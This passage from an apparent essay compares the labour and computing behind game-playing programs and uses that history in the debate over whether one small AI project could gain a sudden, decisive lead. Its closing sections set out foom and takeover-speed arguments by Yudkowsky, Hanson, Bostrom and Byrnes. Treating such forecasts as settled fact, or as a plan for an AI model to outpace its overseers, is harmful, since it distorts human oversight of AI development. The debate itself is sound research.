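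In Othello, Li and colleagues' method scored 32–41% against the lowest setting of Egaroucid, a dedicated Othello program. Across the ten games tested, dedicated programs at higher settings won nearly every time. We can't compare the Othello score with human play without knowing how people do against Egaroucid's lowest setting. The score also understates what AI can do in Othello, because Li and colleagues were looking for a general method rather than trying to build the best possible Othello program.

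Chess is the nearest game with detailed costs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes 34 chess programs that two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote between February and April 2026. Acher gave the agents no chess knowledge and did not suggest algorithms. He installed missing tools, reported errors and asked for stronger play.

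The median session took 10 prompts and 2.3 hours. In mainstream programming languages, the median program cost about $40 at a standard price for the text the models processed. Acher and Jézéquel then had most of the programs play opponents of known strength:

| Language | Prompts | Cost | Agent's own estimate of the rating | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 3 | $2, probably incomplete | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
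| Rust | 55 | $103 | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| C++ | 16 | $114 | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 |
| Python | 10 | $40 | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| Assembly | 12 | $66 | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| COBOL | 24 | $474 | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 |

The table shows only some of the programs, including the two strongest. The $2 for the Java program is hard to believe, because the log records only 14,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of output from the agent, too few for a program of nearly 4,900 lines. The $103 for the Rust program is a better guide to the cost of that level of play.

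Acher and Jézéquel place the best programs between a solid club player and a weak expert. The best human chess players have ratings above 2800, although ratings from games between programs are not directly comparable. The agents' programs therefore reached only the lower part of the human range in chess. Acher did not push the agents to go further, and ended each session once progress stalled or the program could play full games. A larger budget or newer models might get much further.

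Most of the agents' own estimates were too high, many by hundreds of points, because the agents played too few test games and gave their programs too little time per move. A team that relied on such estimates could easily believe its program had passed the best humans when it hadn't.

Acher also had an agent translate the Java program into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version reached 1922, but the COBOL version reached only 1404 because it ran the same design much more slowly.

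### Beating people and solving the game

Solving checkers and Othello took far more computing than beating the best people at them. According to *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers* (2007), a University of Alberta press release, the checkers proof took 18 and a half years and an average of 50 computers a day. The work stopped for several years before 2001, and the average of 50 applies only to the final year, so multiplying the two figures gives a total, 925 computer-years, that is much too high.

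The proof combined endgame databases with a search forward from the opening. By 2005 the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. For the forward search, one program chose positions that still needed a result and sent them to other computers. Chinook searched each position for about 15 seconds, and if that did not settle it, another program ran for 100 seconds.

The computers processed 15.1 million positions this way. If every position needed both searches, the work would take about 55 computer-years, which is consistent with 50 computers running for a little over a year.

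Takizawa solved Othello in 2023 as the sole author, working at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. He did most of the calculations under a rule that lets employees spend a fifth of their working time on their own projects, and he used the company's computer cluster. The proof had three main steps:

1. List all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images as the same, and have Edax estimate the result of each. At ten seconds per position, this took almost a year of one core's time.
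2. Choose 2,587 of them whose estimated results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.
3. Prove each estimate by searching forward to positions with 36 empty squares and having a modified version of Edax solve those.

All 2,587 estimates were correct. Step 3 required solving 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do it. At the speed Takizawa measured, that search would take about 1,300 years on one 3 GHz core. It would cost roughly $120,000 to $470,000 at an assumed price of one to four cents per core-hour. Logistello's 1997 computer would have needed about 100,000 years for the same search.

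Here is the computing in processor cycles, assuming 2 GHz machines for the checkers search and database work that grew in proportion to the number of positions:

| | Preparing to beat people | Solving the game | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 5 × 10^18 | about 300 |
| Othello | 1.1 × 10^16 | about 1.3 × 10^20 | about 12,000 |

Takizawa published the code and results so that others can check them. He also proposed a goal he called semi-strong solving, in which a program always plays the best move, even after its opponent has made a mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) achieves this for Othello on a 6 × 6 board by covering every position that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes. It does not check Takizawa's result for the full board.

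### How fast the cost fell

The computing time needed for this kind of work fell quickly. The Alberta team took from 1989 to 1996 to finish the eight-piece databases, but repeated the work in a month in 2001. That is about 84 times faster, which means the time halved every one to two years. The comparison is rough because the team was also developing its software during the first attempt and probably used a different number of machines each time. All of Logistello's preparation would now take about two days on a 16-core desktop.

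Better code contributed too. Near the end of a game, Logistello examined 2.4 million positions a second for each gigahertz of clock speed, while Edax examines 12 million. This fivefold difference comes from both better code and processors that do more in each cycle. A 3 GHz core also has 15 times the clock speed of Logistello's processor, so Edax running on one examines about 75 times as many positions a second as Logistello did.

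Most of the cost of these projects was labour, so cheaper computers alone would not have lowered it much. On the earlier estimates, free computers would have cut Chinook's full cost by about 12% and the other two programs' by about 8%. They would also have saved some labour, such as part of Lake's work dividing up the databases.

The larger saving comes from published knowledge. Buro worked out his methods over several years, but a programmer can now read his papers and study his source code. A reasonable guess is that a good programmer could write a champion-beating Othello program in one to four months. At the earlier wage, adjusted for inflation, that would cost $11,000 to $44,000, compared with $430,000 for Logistello. The cost would have fallen by a factor of 10 to 40 in 29 years, halving every five to nine years.

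AI agents have probably lowered the cost much further. The most expensive of their chess programs cost less than $500. If an agent could write a champion-beating Othello program for that amount, the cost would have fallen almost 900-fold since 1997. Neither study tested this, but it seems likely because the agents already used alpha-beta search in their chess programs, Buro's methods are public, and Edax needs to look only ten ply ahead to match the best human players.

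## What other games required, and whether these three were typical

Programs have also matched or beaten the best people in backgammon, chess, Go and poker, and come close in bridge. Some of these projects were as small as Logistello. Others needed far more labour or computing than Chinook:

| Game and program | Core team | Years | Computing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon: TD-Gammon | one researcher at IBM | late 1980s–1998 | 1.5 million training games | about level with the best players |
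| Chess: Deep Thought | a few graduate students | 1985–1989 | custom chess chips | lost both games to the world champion |
| Chess: Deep Blue | three main scientists at IBM, plus others | 1989–1997 | up to 480 custom chips | beat the world champion 3.5–2.5 |
| Go: AlphaGo | 20 authors on the first paper | about 2014–2017 | 48 specialised chips in its 2016 match | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and Ke Jie 3–0 |
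| Go: KataGo | one main programmer | 2019 | under 30 graphics processors for 19 days | overtook a program that had beaten professionals 20–0 |
| Two-player limit poker: Cepheus | four authors | 2015 | 900 processor-years | practically unbeatable |
| Two-player no-limit poker: Libratus | two researchers | 2017 | over 15 million processor-hours | beat four professionals |
| Six-player poker: Pluribus | the same two | 2019 | 12,400 processor-hours | beat professionals |
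| Bridge: GIB | one programmer | 1998 | about 50 simulated deals per decision | narrowly lost a short match to champions |
| Bridge, card play only: NooK | a small company | 2022 | no figure | beat eight champions |

### Backgammon

In backgammon, as in checkers, an early win made a program look stronger than it was. In 1979 a program by Hans Berliner, who invented the B* search that Sheppard later used, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. Berliner then analysed the games and concluded that Villa had played better. The program had chosen the wrong play in eight of the 73 positions that offered a real choice. Discover notes that backgammon enthusiasts attributed the result to luck.

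Gerald Tesauro began working on neural networks for backgammon at IBM in the late 1980s. His first program, Neurogammon, learned from expert games. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned from games against itself, using a method that descends from Samuel's work on checkers. If the network estimates its expected winnings at 0.2 points in one position and 0.5 after the next turn, training moves the first estimate a little towards the second. At the end of the game, training moves the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, these corrections spread back to earlier positions.

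TD-Gammon's final network had about 50,000 weights, and the program used it to score roughly 20 possible plays per turn. If a game lasts 60 turns, training took

1.5 million games × 60 turns × 20 plays × 50,000 weights ≈ 9 × 10^13 multiplications

Even at ten processor cycles per multiplication, this is only about a tenth of the computing used to prepare Chinook or Logistello. If Tesauro spent a quarter to a half of his time on backgammon for ten years, the work took 2.5 to 5 person-years, similar to Logistello.

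In 1998 TD-Gammon lost a 100-game match to the world champion, Malcolm Davis, by eight points. If a single game has a standard deviation of three points, luck would typically shift the total by about 30 points, so the match shows only that the two were close. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the games and thought the program might have been superhuman, apart from one terrible doubling decision that probably lost it the match.

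Backgammon may have been an unusually easy case. Sturtevant, in *When will human intelligence be surpassed?*, calls it "very well suited" to Tesauro's techniques. One likely reason is that the dice force a program into varied positions even when it plays only itself. In Othello, Buro had to create that variety deliberately.

### Chess

At Carnegie Mellon University, a few graduate students led by Feng-hsiung Hsu designed chips for chess and built them into two machines, ChipTest and Deep Thought. The machines had reached grandmaster level by the late 1980s. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, easily won both games of a short match against Deep Thought.

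Closing the remaining gap took much longer. IBM hired members of the team, and several people worked on the project full time for eight years. Three to six full-time staff over those years, plus part-time students earlier, amount to roughly 30 to 55 person-years, compared with about 12 for Chinook. Grandmasters also advised the team, and IBM paid for the chip design.

The difference in computing was much larger. Deep Blue searched about 1,250 times as many positions a second as Logistello, by Buro's figures in *Frequently asked questions about the match*. Yet both programs looked about 13 ply ahead, not counting lines they searched more deeply.

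A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and an Othello player about 10. With ideal move ordering, a 13-ply alpha-beta search covers about 35^6.5 ≈ 10^10 positions in chess but only 10^6.5 ≈ 3 million in Othello, so the chess search is about 3,400 times as large. Deep Blue therefore needed most of its extra speed just to search as deeply as Logistello.

Hsu estimated that evaluating a position on one of Deep Blue's chips was equivalent to about 40,000 instructions on an ordinary computer. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, two hours of thinking would equal about 6 × 10^16 instructions. By this measure, Deep Blue did more computing in a single game than Chinook's team needed for all its endgame databases.

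Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov was only modest evidence that it was the better player. It won two games, lost one and drew three, which could easily be luck, as could Chinook's two wins and one loss against Lafferty. The prize fund was $1.1 million, 275 times the prize in the Othello match.

Eight years after Deep Blue's win, chess no longer needed special hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly ratings and finds that by 2005, Shredder 9 had passed human level on a 1,200 MHz processor. That processor runs 8.6 × 10^12 cycles in two hours, the same number Chinook's 1994 machine had for a game. Each cycle did more work in 2005, but the comparison suggests that much of Deep Blue's cost came from reaching that level early.

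### Go

For decades, small teams had little success in Go, which Roy Laird, chairman of the American Go Association's board, described to Discover in 2007 as "the last refuge of human intelligence". Individual programmers wrote most of the leading programs of the 1990s, and around 2000 most experts rated these programs as fairly weak amateurs. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best, listed more than 50 components that a strong program needed, with the weakest one limiting the whole program.

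Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, nine years later. If the first AlphaGo paper's 20 authors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on it for the two years before the match, they put in 10 to 30 person-years. That range overlaps with the estimate for Chinook, but the two projects differed in the computing they used.

The next version, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, ran on a machine with only four of Google's neural-network chips, but training it took much more hardware. DeepMind reported 4.9 million training games in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. With 200 moves per game, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play them, so DeepMind must have used the equivalent of about 1,500 machines.

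KataGo came a little over a year later. David Wu, its main author, improved the training method and reported using about a fiftieth of the computing that comparable programs had needed. After 19 days of training on thirty graphics processors, KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, Facebook's program, which had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. That training amounts to about 13,700 processor-hours, which would cost about $27,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

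KataGo is far better than human champions at normal play, but it also had a weakness that self-play had not exposed. Researchers trained another program to look for ways to beat it and found that KataGo misjudged large groups of stones that formed a circle. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo.

### Poker and bridge

Popular Science dates the first electronic poker player to 1984 and an unbeatable two-player program to 30 years later. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of bets, was the easiest serious form of poker for computers. Michael Bowling and three colleagues produced Cepheus at the University of Alberta, where researchers had worked on poker since the 1990s.

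The poker program Cepheus learned by playing both sides of the game, using a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. At each decision, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much more each option would have won than its current strategy did. It then chose among the options with positive regret, in proportion to the size of that regret. With regrets of +30 for raising, +10 for calling and −20 for folding, it would raise 75% of the time, call 25% of the time and never fold. In a two-player game, the average of these strategies gradually approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run. Cepheus needed 4,800 processors for 68 days.

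No-limit poker allows many more bet sizes than limit poker. In 2017 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon used a supercomputer to build Libratus, which beat four professionals over 120,000 hands. At 2 GHz, its 15 million processor-hours amount to about 10^20 cycles, about 10,000 times what Chinook or Logistello used before play. Two years later the same pair built Pluribus for the six-player game. They trained it in eight days on one server and put the cost of training at less than $150.

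Bridge is harder to assess because it has two parts, the bidding, in which partners describe their hands to each other through agreed signals, and the card play. Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB was already good at card play in 1998, when it came 12th in a field of 35 leading players in a card-play contest, though it lost many points because it could not interpret the bidding. In a 14-deal match against world champions Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, it lost by only about six points. Mahmood had offered £1 million in 1990 for a program that could win, and withdrew the offer after seeing how quickly GIB had improved.

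In 2022 the French company NukkAI tested its bridge program NooK against eight world champions. The champions played the same hands as NooK against the same computer opponents, and NooK did better in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals. This showed that a program could beat champions at an important part of bridge, but the test left out the bidding, and nobody appears to have staged a long match of the full game since. Today's AI may well be strong enough to win one.

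### Does a small team mean a small requirement?

The number of people on a project is a poor measure of the resources it needed. Deep Blue had three principal scientists, fewer than the seven people who had contributed to Chinook by 1991, but they worked on it for much longer and had custom chips. Two people built Libratus, using roughly 1,700 processor-years of computing. TD-Gammon is more comparable to Logistello and Maven because it took little labour and little computing.

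Even where the whole project was cheap, there are several reasons not to expect the same elsewhere.

Researchers may have chosen games they could win. Schaeffer admitted to doing so when he left chess. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, told Verger (2018), in *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance against AI*, that games offered "a constrained kind of environment where we can make progress". The table supports this objection. Chess and Go attracted researchers partly because they were hard, and the first programs to beat their champions needed far more computing than Chinook. Strong play in these games soon required much less computing, as KataGo and the PC chess programs show, but that helps only later teams.

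We may also be forgetting the failures. Nicholas Findler worked on and off for 20 years on a poker program without producing a strong player. Bob Hamman, a perennial world champion, said commercial bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". Some people spent their whole careers on Go programs that never came close to professional strength.

Regular tournaments have preserved a better record of such failures than exists in most fields. Small teams later succeeded in some of the same games, which suggests that many of the earlier projects failed because they came too early rather than because their teams were too small. But a programmer who spent three person-years on Go in 1995 would still have failed, and could not have known that the missing methods were 20 years away. The table supports this objection too, since small teams succeeded in Go only after a large one had shown how.

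Games also have exact rules and a clear score, so a team can test a new idea thousands of times overnight. Every project in the table had this advantage, so we can't tell from the table how much it mattered. Testing took more games in poker and backgammon because luck hides small differences in skill, but small teams could still play those games automatically. A team working on medical treatment or business strategy may wait months for one result, and nothing in these projects suggests that the same methods would need few resources there.

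Falling hardware prices are a weaker objection. Cheaper hardware did help, since a 1,200 MHz processor was an ordinary part in 2005 and did not exist when IBM began its project. But hardware did not become 50 times cheaper between AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, or over 1,000 times cheaper between Libratus and Pluribus, so better methods must account for most of those savings. Hardware mattered more for the first success in a game, before anyone knew how to achieve it efficiently.

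Finally, a small team may have been only the last to contribute to decades of shared work. This objection has the strongest support. Tesauro built on Samuel, Hsu on earlier chess programmers, and Wu on DeepMind. Two of AlphaGo's lead developers, David Silver and Aja Huang, had worked at the University of Alberta, where Silver earned a doctorate. Counting DeepMind's labour would raise the total for KataGo, Wu's one-person project, to at least 11 person-years. Such earlier labour matters most when estimating the work needed in a new field, where a team has no published work to build on.

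Chinook, Logistello and Maven were typical of games in which a fairly simple method already played well. Backgammon was another such game, and took similar resources. Chess required much more search, and Go required a new way of evaluating positions, so the first successes in those games needed resources that an ordinary university group did not have.

### How AI Impacts dates the crossings

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, has estimated how long programs took to cross the human range in several games:

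| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | between about 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33–38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | about 1998 | high professional level only | about 21 |

The dates when programs began and finished crossing the human range depend on what counts as evidence. In checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases the start date partly on a story that IBM's share price rose when shareholders saw Samuel's program. It uses 1994 as the end date because Chinook drew six games with Tinsley that year, though it concludes only that Chinook was close to the level of the best player. It took most of its data from Wikipedia and warns that the accounts there conflict.

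The standard for chess was stricter. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when programs surpassed the best humans to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2902 and the highest human rating was 2851. It does not accept Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as proof, though doing so would shorten the time programs took to cross the human range by nine years. Applying the chess standard to checkers would move the date from 1994 to about 1996, when Chinook had the top rating.

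*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses two results to compare a later version of AlphaGo with Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie in May 2017, and the later version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should win more than half. This assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another, but the May version's three wins suggest that it would have exceeded 11%.

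The range of human skill also differs between games. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) discusses a measure of this range called depth, the number of steps from beginner to champion when each step up means scoring 75% against the player below. Its author recalls figures of about 10 for checkers and backgammon, 11 for chess and bridge, 14 for shogi and 25 for Go.

We can check the chess figure against AI Impacts' numbers. Human ratings run from about 800 to 2882, and a 75% score corresponds to a difference of about 191 points, so the range spans 10.9 steps. Go's wider range may help explain why programs took so long to beat its champions. Range can't explain why chess required so much more than checkers, because their ranges are almost equally wide.

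These estimates don't measure how much work a crossing took, because AI Impacts records dates and playing strength but not labour, money or total computing. We can't infer effort from the dates either, because a game may be neglected for a long time, as checkers was. AI Impacts' index page, *Range of human performance*, lists no separate study of Othello, Scrabble, backgammon, poker or bridge.

### Could a small project make a large advance in AI?

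People have used game programs as evidence in a wider argument about whether one small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world in AI. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this online in 2008 and later published the exchange as a book. Yudkowsky expected a "foom", which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* describes as a rapid, local rise in ability caused by an AI improving itself. He expected the rise to take weeks or hours.

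Hanson thought AI would advance through many small improvements, made by many organisations that share their tools, and that accumulated knowledge matters more than a program's basic design. One of his examples was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that had won tournaments of a space war game. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson as saying Lenat concluded from it that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little.

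In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom also considers how a single project could take a decisive lead. He treats the speed of progress as the effort put into improving an AI divided by how hard the AI is to improve. If the effort rises quickly or the difficulty is low, one project could gain an enormous advantage before others catch up. He thought this would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

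According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a summary of the opening chapter of Bostrom's book, he covers game programs as part of the history of AI. These programs show that tasks people find intellectually demanding can be easy for computers. He does not base his later argument about a sudden advance on them. In reply to that argument, Hanson asked how a small project could out-innovate everyone else across the thousands of components that a broadly capable system would need.

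AlphaGo made game programs much more central to the foom debate. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program supported the foom side on three points. It had become stronger after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. A single laboratory had built it without relying on a market for specialised components. And within about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them. Yudkowsky stressed that all this had happened without an AI improving its own design.

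The first point is strong, since AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. The second is weaker, because DeepMind's lead did not last long. By 2019, Wu had trained a superhuman program on fewer than 30 processors. The third leaves out the decades in which Go programs slowly improved through the amateur ranks. AlphaGo was a large jump, but it covered only the last part of the human range.

Hanson had answered an earlier version of this argument in *How Different AGI Software*, saying that small teams often make large improvements to a single product, so a Go program built by one team was not unusual. A general AI would need abilities as broad as a whole economy's, and Hanson expected that to take many teams. To change sceptics' minds, Hanson asked for a dataset of software projects recording their cost, team size, scope and how suddenly they improved.

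A comment under Hanson's post gives a small example of such data from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that won a long-standing Arimaa challenge had gained about 400 rating points in its final year. Two changes brought about 80 points each, a few brought 25 to 35, and the rest came from many smaller ones. Wu wrote the program alone, years before KataGo, but its progress still came in many small steps, as Hanson would expect.

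Scott Alexander's *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* draws on Grace's compilation of game results, which showed programs spending decades within the range of human ability. This conflicted with Yudkowsky's argument, which Alexander had found convincing, that an AI should cross that range almost at once because the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee.

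One of Alexander's explanations is that a program can be superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, so its overall performance averages out within the human range. Early versions of Maven, for example, chose words brilliantly but mishandled endgames, and GIB played its cards far better than it handled the bidding. Alexander still found it surprising that the average fell within the human range so often.

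In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes the strongest case for small projects. Byrnes predicts that today's language models will never become superintelligent and that a different, more brain-like kind of AI will. Once that approach starts to look relevant, Byrnes guesses, reaching superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, and training to human level might need only one gaming graphics card. By Byrnes's account, *AI 2027* forecast that crossing the same gap with language models would take millions of person-years. Language models have advanced a great deal since Byrnes wrote this, which makes the prediction about them harder to defend.

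Byrnes cites AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which learned from scratch. Scientific American reported that it became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. Byrnes argues that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but going far beyond that level takes very little more. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says the long series of improvements in language models depends on their need for data and computing, and would not apply to brain-like AI.

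Most of the labour on Chinook, by contrast, went into closing the last gap with Tinsley. A few students got Deep Thought to grandmaster level, but beating Kasparov took a corporate team eight more years. AlphaZero could keep improving by playing more games, whereas Chinook's builders had to find and fix its remaining weaknesses largely by hand. Byrnes's estimate therefore depends on a future AI improving as AlphaZero did, across tasks without exact rules or an automatic score.
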